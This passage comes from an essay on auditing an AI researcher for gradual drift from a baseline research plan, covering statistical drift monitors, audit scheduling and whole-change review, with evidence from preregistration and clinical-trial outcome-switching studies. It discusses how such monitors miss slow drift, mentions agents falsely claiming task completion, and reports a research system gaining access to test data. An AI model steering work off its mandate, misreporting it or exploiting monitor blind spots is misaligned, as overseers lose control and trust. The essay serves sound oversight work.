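The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 13, 14, 15 and 16 favorable reversals. Statisticians call this calculation a sign test because it uses only the direction of each reversal. A result of 0.011 would be strong evidence of a lean if a fair process split the reversals evenly, and it depends heavily on that assumption.

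The AI researcher might be right more often than the people who overruled it. If its positions should prevail 70% of the time, the probability of 13 or more favorable reversals out of 16 is about 0.25, which is unremarkable. An auditor could estimate that percentage by asking outside experts to decide a sample of the reopened questions from the evidence available at the time, without telling them who held which position.

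The auditor should compare the rates at which the AI researcher's losses and wins are reversed, because the totals also depend on who won the original decisions. If the AI researcher had lost 65 earlier decisions and won 15, then 13 reversals of losses and 3 of wins would both be a rate of one in five, and the total would be lopsided only because there were more losses to reverse. An AI researcher that reopens only the decisions it lost will still produce a lopsided result, even if every request is honest, so it helps if the overseer sometimes reopens decisions that the AI researcher won.

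Small numbers limit the test further. If favorable and unfavorable reversals are equally likely, the probability that four out of four are favorable is 0.0625, so a program with fewer than five reversals can't reach the usual 5% level. If several reversals concern the same question, the count overstates the independent evidence.

### How many changes it takes to show a lean

Any test for direction faces a similar limit. The average of n independent changes has a standard error of σ ÷ √n, so a true average push of μ stands out from zero by

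z = μ ÷ (σ ÷ √n) = √n × μ ÷ σ

standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a result of at least 1.645. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the expected z has to be 0.842 higher, or 2.487. The number of changes needed is therefore (2.487 × σ ÷ μ)².

| Average push per change | μ ÷ σ | Changes needed | Average movement by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.67 | 14 | 28 points |
| 1 point | 0.33 | 56 | 56 points |
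| 0.6 points | 0.2 | 155 | 93 points |

The last row could not happen in practice, because question A has only 60 points to lose. A push of 0.6 points per change would remove all 60 after about 100 changes, but the test needs about 155 changes to detect a push of that size reliably. After 50 changes, question A would on average have lost half its compute, and the test would have only about a 41% chance of showing a lean.

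The average movement by the time of detection is about 6.2 × σ² ÷ μ, so a slower push moves the program further before anyone can demonstrate it. An overseer who waits for proof of a consistent direction could lose the program before getting that proof, even though its distance from the plan has been obvious for months. Proof of direction would still not prove intent. It makes more sense to let distance alone trigger a review, and to use direction to decide how closely to examine the AI researcher's part in it.

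Pooling helps if a laboratory runs several similar programs. With nine programs, each would need only about 17 changes to reveal a push with μ ÷ σ of 0.2. This assumes that the same AI researcher pushes in the same direction in every program and that random variation is independent across programs.

### When the drift starts before the measurements do

These calculations assume that the auditor knows the normal variation. In practice someone has to estimate it, usually from an early period when nothing seems wrong. A November 2026 experiment on long conversations shows how such an estimate can fail.

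In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three older language models 100-turn conversations that involved tracking, for example, a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Every turn had an exact right answer. In some conversations the questions became harder at set points, and the monitors were supposed to detect the resulting drop in quality. In others the difficulty stayed the same, so that Şenol could set the alarm levels to give few false alarms.

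When the models saw the full conversation so far, their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within twenty turns, even when the questions never got harder. Accuracy also collapsed in the conversations meant to represent normal behavior. Most settings of the accuracy monitor had no alarm threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. Monitors of other measures caught at most 11% of the planned changes within 33 turns.

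Şenol prevented this collapse by giving the models a correct summary of the situation at every turn instead of the full conversation. CUSUM still caught only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with another. This was partly due to a design fault. The monitor averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then ignored its first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, even though some of the changes came at turn 34.

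Şenol later tried a version without this delay. With Llama-3 70B, the first of these models, it caught 14 of 18, but it also raised alarms in 3 of the 12 conversations where nothing had changed. The delay therefore doesn't fully explain the poor result.

Too little data was another reason. In simulations, a monitor of one conversation caught 80% of drops only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, but the actual changes were 10 to 30 points. Pooling six conversations lowered the detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10.

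The early period of a research program can have the same problem. If the auditor estimates σ from the first two months and the AI researcher is already making large, erratic changes, the estimate will be too high, and so will the alarm level. The distance test is safer in this respect because the 60% comes from a plan written before the work began.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) similarly uses a fixed outside standard. It monitors whether a model treats groups of people differently, using a CUSUM that starts on the day of deployment and adds up any excess over a conventional limit of 0.1. The CUSUM can therefore separate models that never met the standard from those that met it and later got worse, which a comparison with each model's own early behavior might not do. Narla tested the monitor only on simulated shifts.

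Clinical trials provide some evidence of what happens if the reference is allowed to change. Jones and colleagues found a median discrepancy rate of 41% across six studies that compared published outcomes with those registered before the trial began. Across 18 studies that used the registry entry as it stood at the time of the check, the median was 26%. The studies covered different trials, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of using a later entry. But Jones and colleagues suggest that researchers often edit the registry to match what they published, and comparing a paper with an edited entry would hide the original discrepancy.

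The auditor may have reason to update some of the numbers. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions research suggesting that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn or their inputs change. An AI researcher that improves over a year might make larger or more frequent changes for good reasons. The auditor could then re-estimate the normal variation while leaving the 60% unchanged. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes another option, a family of tests called e-detectors. Unlike the usual tests, they don't require the auditor to know the exact distribution of the data before the change, and that distribution can rarely be known for AI-generated text.

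Checking the false alarm rate of any of these monitors would take many programs known not to have drifted. By Şenol's formula, a monitor that raises no alarm in n programs without drift could still have a false alarm rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. That is 22% for 12 programs, and getting it down to 5% would take 59. Few laboratories will have 59 comparable programs that they know haven't drifted, so they should treat published false alarm rates as rough guides.

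### How often to audit

More drift can accumulate when audits are less frequent. If the AI researcher takes exactly 2 points from question A with each change, an auditor who checks the 10-point limit after every change catches the drift at 12 points. An auditor who checks every five changes finds exactly 10 points at the first audit, which doesn't exceed the limit, and catches the drift at 20. With an audit every twenty changes, question A has already lost 40 points by the first audit.

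More frequent audits take more work. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay describe how factories handle this tradeoff. Sampling less often saves money on inspection but lets more defective products through, so factories choose the sampling interval, sample size and alarm level together. A research overseer can't put a price on a lost month of alignment research as easily, but can run quick checks often and labor-intensive ones rarely. For example, software can recalculate the compute shares after every change, while people match the plan's elements perhaps every thirty changes.

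Frequent significance tests also produce false alarms by chance. Testing each month's changes separately at the 5% level gives about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter level for each test fixes this but makes real drift harder to detect. In one of Şenol's calculations, allowing for 67 checks instead of one raised the smallest detectable drop in accuracy from 24 points to 38. CUSUM needs no such correction, because its false alarm rate is already calculated for a check after every observation.

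Audits should be scheduled by the number of changes as well as by the calendar. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, shows how a monitor that runs on clock time can go wrong. The monitor kept a "frustration" score for a coding agent, which rose when the agent ran into trouble and decayed with a half-life of 150 seconds. An alarm sounded whenever the score was at least 0.7. Modgil replayed the same 20 recorded runs with different artificial pauses between the agent's actions.

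With pauses of a second or less, the score crossed 0.7 in all 20 runs and stayed above it, so the alarm was almost constant. With pauses of 60 seconds it crossed 0.7 in only one run, and with pauses of 150 seconds or more it never did. The agent's actions were the same each time. A CUSUM that counted errors per action raised identical alarms at all nine pause lengths.

Modgil's monitor worked on a scale of seconds, and the study covered only one kind of agent, but the same thing can happen to a monthly audit. If an AI researcher goes from 5 changes a week to 50, an audit that used to cover about 20 changes now covers about 200. Auditing after every 30 changes would keep the number per audit constant. The overseer still needs a deadline for each audit, because a question that everyone has stopped working on generates no changes.

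### What to measure

The compute share is convenient because a computer can record it without asking the AI researcher. But it could stay at 60% while the work labeled question A turned into something else. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a similar example from banking, in which an AI agent approves 73% of credit applications every month while its reasons change, so monitoring the approval rate doesn't reveal the change. The paper suggests also tracking the agent's stated reasoning, but warns that this is only a proxy and can't certify that the real reasoning is unchanged.

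Some measures can improve while the work gets worse. As the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, one of the models Şenol tested, fell from 61% to 8%, a score for the similarity of its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model was reasoning consistently from a wrong picture of the situation. A research program that has drifted to an easier question might likewise produce cleaner results and fewer failed runs, so an overseer shouldn't take smooth progress as a sign that the program is on course.

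It is better to measure what the overseer wants to preserve. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tests a monitor that tracks an agent's role, its goal and the evidence for its claims across a whole task. With the two larger of three AI models as judges, it scored above 93% on F1, which combines the share of drifting cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It also left at least 95.8% of the harmless cases unflagged.

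These were single tasks, much shorter than a research program. The monitor also had trouble with agents that falsely claimed to have finished a task, unless the environment showed whether it was complete. Research often lacks such a signal, since a computer's records don't show that a question has been answered.

An auditor can draw a random sample of recent experiments assigned to question A and ask experts, who don't know who proposed them, whether any possible result would change the answer to that question. If the proportion of experiments that could change the answer falls from 80% to 40% while question A's share of compute stays at 60%, the amount of relevant work has halved. The AI researcher can't easily prepare for this check because the experiments are chosen at random.

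However, adding measures increases false alarms. Ten independent CUSUMs that each give one false alarm per 252 changes would together give about one per 25 changes. Three or four well-chosen measures, named in the baseline plan, are probably enough for routine audits, and matching all the elements can catch what they miss.

The auditor should also keep using old measures after the program replaces them. Once an AI grader replaces the experts, its scores can't be compared directly with theirs. If the experts keep grading even 20 random transcripts per study, the auditor can still tell whether the tests have become better at catching deception or the new grader just gives higher scores.

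## Telling drift from a justified change of plan

All of these measurements count any departure from the baseline plan as drift. But good research often departs from its plan because the researchers have learned something, so a large distance from the baseline may be a sign that the program is working well. Conversely, a team that kept studying question A for two years after its first experiment showed the question was pointless would have a drift score of zero.

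Simine Vazire, the editor-in-chief of *Psychological Science*, also says in the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan* that deviating from the plan for a single study may, in some cases, be much better than sticking to it.

### What keeping to a plan can guarantee

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) give a statistical version of this objection in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*. They argue that a test is valid if its assumptions hold and its calculation accounts for every way the researcher used the data, regardless of when the researcher wrote the plan. A researcher who looks at the data first can therefore still reach a valid conclusion, and following a preregistered plan perfectly does not fix a bad analysis.

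They demonstrate this with a million simulated comparisons of two populations that don't differ, so every positive result is a false alarm. A valid test at the 5% level should give false alarms 5% of the time.

| Procedure | False alarms at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| No plan. Look at which sample has the larger median, predict a difference in that direction, and adjust the calculation for having looked | 5% |
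| The same, without the adjustment | 10% |
| Follow a registered plan that assumes a normal distribution, when the data have a different one | More than 5% |

The result in the first row is valid even though the researcher took almost everything, including the hypothesis, from the data. The third researcher followed the plan exactly but still got too many false alarms.

This is a good argument against treating every deviation as a fault, but a weaker one against measuring deviations. The first two procedures differ only in whether the researcher corrected for having looked at the data, and a reader can't check this without knowing the researcher looked. Devezer and colleagues accept that preregistration helps with documentation, though they deny that it makes a test valid. Their argument is also about inference from data, and researchers can spend years drawing valid inferences about the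 wrong question.

Staying close to the plan isn't reassuring either. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the two agents mentioned earlier, which never dropped a failing approach, both gave up their most ambitious targets within the first of six days. They did so after rejecting promising directions on the basis of low-quality or synthetic data. A chart of their distance from the original goal would have jumped on the first day and then stayed flat, though they were wrong both to give up those targets and to keep to a failing approach afterwards.

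### Keeping two references

If the overseer accepts that plans should change, later audits need a reference to compare the program with. If every approved amendment resets that reference, the program's measured distance from it returns to zero after each approval, and the audit adds only paperwork to the review of individual changes.

Suppose instead that the reference never changes, and that after a thorough review the overseer cuts question A's share of the compute from 60% to 45%. Every later audit will show a distance of 15 points, over the 10-point limit. People will learn to ignore the alarm, and if the share then slides to 35%, the alarm will look the same as before.

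The overseer can avoid both problems by keeping two references, the original plan and the latest amended plan, and reporting the distance from each.

| Question A's share: original, amended, actual | Distance from original | Distance from amended | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 59% | 1 | 1 | The work is following the plan |
| 60%, 40%, 40% | 20 | 0 | Approved changes have added up |
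| 60%, 60%, 45% | 15 | 15 | Someone changed the work without approval |
| 60%, 40%, 58% | 2 | 18 | An approved change never took effect |

An auditor needs the original plan to catch the problem in the second row and the amended plan to catch the one in the fourth.

This still leaves the problem of the alarm that never stops. One solution is to reset the alarm whenever the overseer reviews and endorses the total change, while still comparing the program with the original 60% at every review. In the earlier example, where question A loses 2 points at a time, the alarm first sounds at 48%. If the overseer endorses the total change, the next alarm sounds when the share has moved more than 10 points from 48%, which happens at 36%, and the one after that at 24%. To reach 20%, the program therefore has to pass three reviews, of total changes of 12, 24 and 36 points, whereas under per-change review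 it needed only twenty approvals of 2 points each.

### Would anyone choose the change in one step?

The second row of the table could describe either cumulative drift or adaptation, and no measure of distance can tell them apart. The definition of adaptation suggests a way to find out, which is to ask informed people whether they endorse the change as a whole. A whole-change test might go as follows:

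1. The auditor chooses at least three reviewers who know the field and took no part in the approvals.
2. Someone other than the AI researcher describes the original and current programs side by side, in the same format, including what each could tell the laboratory a year from now.
3. The auditor adds the evidence for and against the changes, and notes who produced each item.
4. Each reviewer answers alone: "If the program were still following the original plan today, and you knew all this, would you move it to the current program in one step?" They also state how confident they are.
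5. The reviewers discuss their answers and then answer again. The auditor keeps both sets.

The question starts from the original plan so that money already spent on the current program doesn't count in its favor. Returning to the original plan may be expensive, but the overseer can consider that when deciding what to do about the result.

The imaginary program on tests for deception can illustrate a pass. Question A is whether detection gets worse when a model recognizes the test, and question B is which cues let the model recognize it. Suppose the experts read 200 transcripts from the first study and find that the models recognized the test in 196 of them. The other four are too few for a comparison. Over the next few months, the overseer approves a series of shifts that cut question A's share of compute from 60% to 25% and raise question B's from 25% to 60%.

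The reviewers would probably say yes. The aim hasn't changed, since nobody can answer question A until the team can build tests that models don't recognize, and answering question B is the obvious way to learn how to build them. The reviewers might add a condition that question A gets its compute back once such tests exist.

In a second version of the program, question A still gets 57% of the compute, so the distance alarm doesn't go off. But the team now studies only one of the three models, an AI grader has replaced the experts, and someone updates a leaderboard of prompts every week. Each change had a reason. The other two models were slow to run, the experts had a backlog, and the leaderboard made progress easy to see.

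The side-by-side description looks much worse for this program. The original program would show the laboratory whether it can rely on its tests when deciding what to release. The current one would produce a single model's score from a grader that disagreed with the experts on nine of 100 transcripts, and nobody has checked whether those nine were the deceptive ones. The reviewers would probably not choose this change in one step, so the program fails after moving 3 points, even though the other passes after moving 35.

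### Harder cases

Reviewers may find nothing wrong with any single approval and still reject the total change. This can happen when most of the harm occurs at one point. Suppose question A needs at least 30% of the compute to be answered before the laboratory's next release. The first fifteen shifts of 2 points only delay the answer, and each may be worth the delay. The sixteenth cuts the share to 28%, so the answer will come too late. The overseer could restore question A to 30% and keep the benefits of the earlier shifts.

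Sometimes there is no such point, and the reviewers have different priorities from the people who approved the changes. The auditor should then ask the approvers whether they knew something that the description left out. If they didn't, the reviewers' judgment of the combined changes should prevail, because the approvers only judged each change separately.

The overseers' own standards may also have moved along with the program. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition over two days, seven of them in one long evening. Schipper had written down some points beforehand to keep the standard constant, but a script later showed that it had dropped by three quarters of a level. This is one judge's account, but it gives overseers reason not to trust their own standards to stay constant over years.

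Outside reviewers help, unless the whole field has shifted in the same way. When the overseers freeze the plan, they could also judge five or six hypothetical changes to it and record their verdicts and reasons. Later reviewers would judge the same changes without seeing the earlier verdicts. If they accept changes that the original overseers refused, the standard has moved. This may be justified, since people learn, but someone should be able to explain why.

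The hardest cases are those in which the AI researcher produced the evidence for its own proposals. In the example that passed, human experts had read the transcripts. If the AI researcher had both run and interpreted the study, the reviewers would have had little independent reason to believe that the models recognized the tests.

Asking the AI researcher to repeat the experiment isn't enough, because false results can be almost perfectly reproducible, as Devezer and colleagues show. In one of their simulations, large errors in measuring one variable hid a strong effect, and repeated studies with the same flaw reliably found nothing. It would be better for a separate team to repeat the one or two decisive experiments with a different measure. The reviewers can also answer the question twice, once using all the evidence and once leaving out what the AI researcher produced. If their answers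 differ, the overseer knows to check the AI researcher's results.

Other AI systems can do some of this checking. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with separate "audit agents" that examine the saved record of the work and can rerun analyses. When Queen and colleagues planted errors in these records, an audit agent scored 96.5% on F1. Human reviewers who could question an audit agent reported planted errors at nine times the rate of those who had only the paper and the code. These experiments tested whether claims match the record, but a reviewer in a whole-change test also has to decide whether the work was worth doing.

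### How well can anyone judge research directions?

Even experts are only moderately good at this. For the TASTE benchmark, Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards, the preferences they were highly confident in matched those of people outside the discussion 68% of the time.

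For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that experienced researchers match the labels on these 92 relatively clear cases 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

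The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the people who labeled the proposals had discussed them, while each model answered alone. When a reader raised this online, Baig and colleagues conceded that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Fable 5 also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. When both proposals answered the same prompt, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. An AI reviewer might likewise give a program too much credit for matching the wording of its plan.

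All of these figures measure agreement between people, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. Still, they contrast sharply with results on other research skills. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently models choose experiments when given a fixed problem. Claude Opus 5.5 used less than half as much compute for its experiments as the best human expert on each task. An AI researcher could therefore be excellent at choosing the next experiment but poor at judging whether the program should pursue the question behind it, and each of its proposals would still look good to a reviewer.

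In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, knowing where a field is heading is different from knowing whether one program still serves its purpose, especially if the whole field is drifting.

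It seems sensible to let AI systems prepare the comparison and let people make the judgment, though people will often be wrong too. Suppose that one in five programs that trigger an alarm has drifted, and that a reviewer judges any program correctly 77% of the time. Out of 100 such programs, the reviewer would reject about 15 of the 20 that had drifted and about 18 of the 80 that had changed plans for good reason, so more than half of the rejections would be mistakes. If three reviewers made independent errors and decided by majority, about 62% of the rejections would be correct. Real reviewers share some of their errors, so the actual figure would probably be lower.

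The reasons for disagreement suggest how to improve on this. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which a discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and a small experiment could settle some of these. A further 21% arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. A clear statement of the program's aim should help with those.

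### What to do after a flag

The overseer has three options after an alarm and a whole-change test: ratify the change, restore the plan, or pause.

Ratifying means openly approving the total change in a single amendment that shows the original text beside the new one. For individual studies, the psychologists Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton have designed a suitable form, described by the Association for Psychological Science. Researchers use it to record the original plan, what changed, when and why, and how the change affects the interpretation of the results. Willroth and Atherton also surveyed 34 journal editors, who said disclosed deviations would not greatly affect their opinion of a paper but they would react badly to undisclosed ones. An overseer has reason to feel the same way, and an AI researcher that expects open changes to be judged fairly has less to gain from hiding them.

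An overseer can restore the plan and still keep some of the changes. In the example that failed, the overseer could bring back the experts and the two missing models and let the team keep its leaderboard. Restoration is much easier if the system saves its earlier states. While Queen and colleagues were developing DiscoveryAgent, their audit agents reported that the system had gained access to test data it should not have seen. The researchers found the round in which this happened, returned to an earlier checkpoint, closed the gap and reran the affected research. A rollback repairs files and code, but it can't withdraw a conclusion that the laboratory has already acted on.

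A pause suits cases where the reviewers disagree, or where the argument for the change depends on evidence that only the AI researcher has produced. Because so many rejections could be mistaken, pausing is often a better first response than restoring the earlier plan. The pause can be limited to work that depends on the disputed change, so the rest of the program continues. It also needs a deadline. If the reviewers haven't decided by then, the plan should return to its last ratified version. Otherwise, an AI researcher could keep a change in place by prolonging the argument.

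### Putting people where the objective changes

An overseer can also try to prevent drift by making the larger choices themselves. DiscoveryAgent divides research into rounds that each test one hypothesis. Within a round, a "director" agent decides what to do next and assigns analyses and literature searches to other agents without asking anyone. Between rounds, the scientist reads the accumulated findings, questions an audit agent about them, and then selects, edits or replaces the next hypothesis.

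This directs human attention to the decisions that AI systems seem to make least well. In predicting the effects of changes to proteins, a run with an expert choosing the hypotheses beat a fully autonomous run, and the resulting model outperformed all but one of 106 existing methods. In classifying stars, the system beat expert-designed features without any human steering. Both tasks had a fixed score, so neither shows whether steering keeps a research program on its aim.

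Choosing one hypothesis at a time is still per-change review, although the changes are larger and a person makes them. A scientist could pick a sensible next hypothesis twenty times and end up far from the original question. Another agent proposes the candidates, which gives it some influence over the direction even if the scientist makes every choice. Scientists could reduce this influence by writing down their own hypothesis before they see the candidates, and by rereading the original aim before they choose.

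## What checks against registered plans have found in human research

For more than twenty years, researchers have compared finished studies with their registered plans, mostly in medicine. These comparisons are the longest record of what happens when somebody checks work against a plan written beforehand. The researchers have usually found differences that the published papers didn't mention, and have had little success getting the papers corrected.

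### The first preregistered psychology studies

In February 2015 the journal *Psychological Science* published its first article with a "Preregistered" badge. To earn the badge, authors had to declare that a permanent public plan existed, and they could list deviations on a form. Nobody reviewed the plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined all 23 articles that received the badge up to November 2017, which had 38 plans in total. They had to set aside 11 plans, four because they couldn't establish which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis.

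Two raters then compared each of the remaining 27 studies with its plan on six points: the research question, the variables, the sample size, the rules for excluding data, the procedure and the analysis. On each point they recorded no deviation, full disclosure of every deviation, or at least one undisclosed deviation. They accepted disclosure anywhere, including footnotes and supplements. They worked independently, resolved their disagreements through discussion, and later asked the authors to check the results.

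Two of the 27 studies followed their plans on all six points, and one deviated but disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the article didn't fully disclose, most often in the analysis (13 studies) or the exclusion rules (12).

Some deviations in the sample were trivial, such as one team recruiting 81 children instead of 80, which it disclosed. Others could have affected the findings. Twelve studies excluded data under rules that weren't in the plan, and only four of these fully disclosed it. Claesen and colleagues did not measure how the deviations affected results, and they stress that they have no evidence of manipulation. Authors told them that some changes came from journal reviewers and some from typing errors in the plan. Authors also said they had left out some details that seemed too obvious to write down, such as removing duplicate entries from the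 same internet address.

The raters found it surprisingly hard to work out what the authors had planned. "Racial prejudice" in a plan became "racial bias" in the article, and "located in the US" became "US citizen". The first change may not affect the meaning, but the second could change who took part. In another case, the plan listed possible predictors for a statistical model and the article reported one specific model. The raters recorded no deviation because the model was compatible with the plan.

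This rule favors vague plans, as Claesen and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a study of gambling research in which raters could not determine, for 40.6% of their scores, whether researchers had followed their plans. An auditor of a research program should report such cases separately, because counting them as compliance would reward an AI researcher for writing a vague plan.

After hearing from the authors, Claesen and colleagues changed 14 of their 162 judgments, 11 of them in the authors' favor. Another eight remained in dispute. Two careful readers had therefore agreed on the wrong answer for roughly one judgment in twelve. It makes sense to let an AI researcher respond to an audit's draft findings, as long as it has to cite a passage in the plan or the log.

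*A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (Poole, Linden and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same method to a sample of 31 preregistered studies. The reviewers couldn't find one of the plans, and 14 others had too little detail to check. Ten of those 14 were for treatment trials, whose registries don't ask how the researchers will analyze the data. Two more papers linked to plans for larger projects instead of the study itself.

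Of the 14 studies left, one had no deviations and three disclosed all of them, so 28% passed. In the earlier sample, 11% passed (3 of 27), but with so few studies the difference could easily be due to chance. The coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.58), and Poole and colleagues describe the work as time-consuming and mentally demanding. They suggest that researchers present the hypothesis, variables and analysis as similarly as possible in the plan and the paper. This would also help a research program, since an AI researcher can easily write its progress reports under the same headings as the baseline plan.

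### How often clinical trials depart from their registrations

Medicine has much more data. A clinical trial measures several outcomes, such as blood pressure after six months or the number of deaths. The researchers choose one or more primary outcomes in advance as the main test of the treatment, and the rest are secondary. Outcome switching means reporting outcomes that differ from the plan, for example by dropping a primary outcome or presenting a secondary one as primary.

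*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combines 89 articles that each checked a set of studies for such discrepancies. Nearly all of the articles covered medical research. The confidence intervals below show the uncertainty about the average, and the prediction intervals show the range where another similar article's result would probably fall.

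| What differed | Share of studies, 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| At least one primary outcome | 29–37% | 10–68% |
| At least one secondary outcome | 50–75% | 13–95% |
| Sample size | 26–44% | 8–78% |
| Analysis | 19–52% | 4–86% |

The prediction intervals are too wide for an overseer to take "about a third" as the expected rate for a new program. The reviewers tested whether field, publication year or type of plan explained the variation in primary outcomes, and found no clear answer. There was no trend over time, so there is no sign that the problem is shrinking.

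An estimated 4–19% of studies with a changed outcome disclosed a change. The figures in the table include both disclosed and undisclosed changes, because many of the 89 articles didn't separate the two. For 35 of the articles, the reviewers could not determine which version of the registration the checkers had used.

### COMPare: 67 trials in six weeks

Most of these articles only counted discrepancies, but COMPare, a University of Oxford project, also tried to get them corrected. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines under which authors should report every planned outcome and explain any changes.

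For each trial, one researcher listed the outcomes from a plan dated before the trial began, using the full protocol if it was public and the registry entry if not. The researcher then searched the paper and its appendices for each outcome. A second person checked the list, and a senior academic repeated the whole extraction. If a paper declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

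Even so, the papers for 58 of the 67 trials (87%) misreported something. The plans contained 915 outcomes, and the papers left out 386 of them, 19 primary and 367 secondary. The papers also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that they were new.

These totals depend partly on how one counts outcomes. The team treated each time of measurement as a separate outcome, so a single trial that measured depression and anxiety repeatedly contributed 21 undeclared outcomes. The trial's investigators objected that this exaggerated the problem. The counting method has less effect on the share of trials that misreported anything. The team also published its coding sheets, so annoyed authors and editors could check them for mistakes, and it acknowledges two errors among 756 discrepancies.

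Peer reviewers and editors had approved all of these papers, probably without comparing most of them with the plans. Cummins and colleagues cite a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. Giving reviewers the plan may not be enough. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* mentions a trial in which researchers sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, with no detectable benefit. An overseer who attaches the baseline plan to every request could also see no benefit, so it seems better to make the comparison a specific person's job.

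Checking studies against their registered plans takes a lot of work. Each COMPare assessment took one to seven hours. At that rate, checking a program of 50 studies would take 50 to 350 hours, and that would not include checking whether the studies still served the program's aim. Goldacre and colleagues dropped their plans to continue the project because of the workload and because journals rejected most of their letters. They point out that a journal could work faster, since an editor can ask the authors about an apparent discrepancy instead of proving it first. An overseer can likewise ask an AI researcher about apparent discrepancies in its work.

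### What happened to the correction letters

The team sent a letter about each of the 58 trials, reporting the discrepancies and the breach of CONSORT without speculating about motives.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, all online and some also in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
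| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

Only one trial's outcome reporting received a formal correction, 149 words in the *BMJ*.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the paper with the registration and protocol, and that it lacked the space to report every planned outcome. Its 22 trials had nonetheless included 63 undeclared new outcomes. *JAMA* considered inaccurate registrations more an issue for those who oversee the registries. The editors of *Annals* preferred protocols to registry entries, but none of the journal's five trials had a publicly available pre-trial protocol.

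*Annals* also argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". But COMPare had accepted any change that the authors declared.

A companion paper by Goldacre and colleagues analyzes replies from the researchers who ran the trials. Twenty teams answered the 23 published letters. Eight acknowledged a specific discrepancy, six of them with caveats or further mistakes. Others replied that trials are hard to run, that the main result would not have changed, or that they had no reason to manipulate anything.

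One team made a better argument, saying that it had fixed its outcomes before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. If so, it could not have picked outcomes to favor a treatment, although it should still have told readers about changes made after the trial began. This defense would be weaker for a research program, because a change can take the program away from its aim even if nobody has seen any results.

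Three teams admitted a mistake but misidentified it, saying they should have updated the registry entry afterwards to match what they reported. Such an update would have been a form of re-baselining and would have hidden the discrepancy.

Goldacre and colleagues were judging replies to their own criticism, so their classification of some replies as "rhetoric" deserves some caution. The counts of published letters and corrections don't depend on that classification, and they show that a paper can remain unchanged even after a well-documented discrepancy becomes public.

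### Do the changes favor significant results?

Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, collect evidence that researchers' changes to outcomes often favor statistically significant results. This pattern creates bias, whereas random changes would add confusion but little bias. They did not search the literature systematically, so their review is more useful as a source of examples than for estimating averages.

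In one group of trials from high-impact journals, checkers found 180 major discrepancies. Only 82 had the p-values needed to judge their direction, and 54 of these (66%) favored significant results. If both directions were equally likely, at least 54 of the 82 would favor significance about 0.3% of the time. The other 98 discrepancies could change that percentage, especially if researchers tended to leave out results that weren't significant.

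The 2023 meta-analysis is less clear. Across 24 articles, an estimated 49–66% of discrepancies favored significant results, a range that barely includes an even split. But in the seven articles that allowed a comparison, studies with discrepancies were no more likely to report significant results than studies without them. This may be because researchers whose planned outcome is significant have no reason to switch, and switching only brings the others up to the same rate of significant results. If so, an auditor who checked only whether each study reported significant results would miss the switching.

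Prieto and colleagues describe a study that found selective reporting in 72 of 82 registered stroke trials published between 2020 and 2022. Negative findings tended to be associated with omitted or demoted outcomes, and positive findings with added or promoted ones. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* covers 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. Only 13 had been registered before they began, and four of these reported a single primary outcome that matched an unaltered registration.

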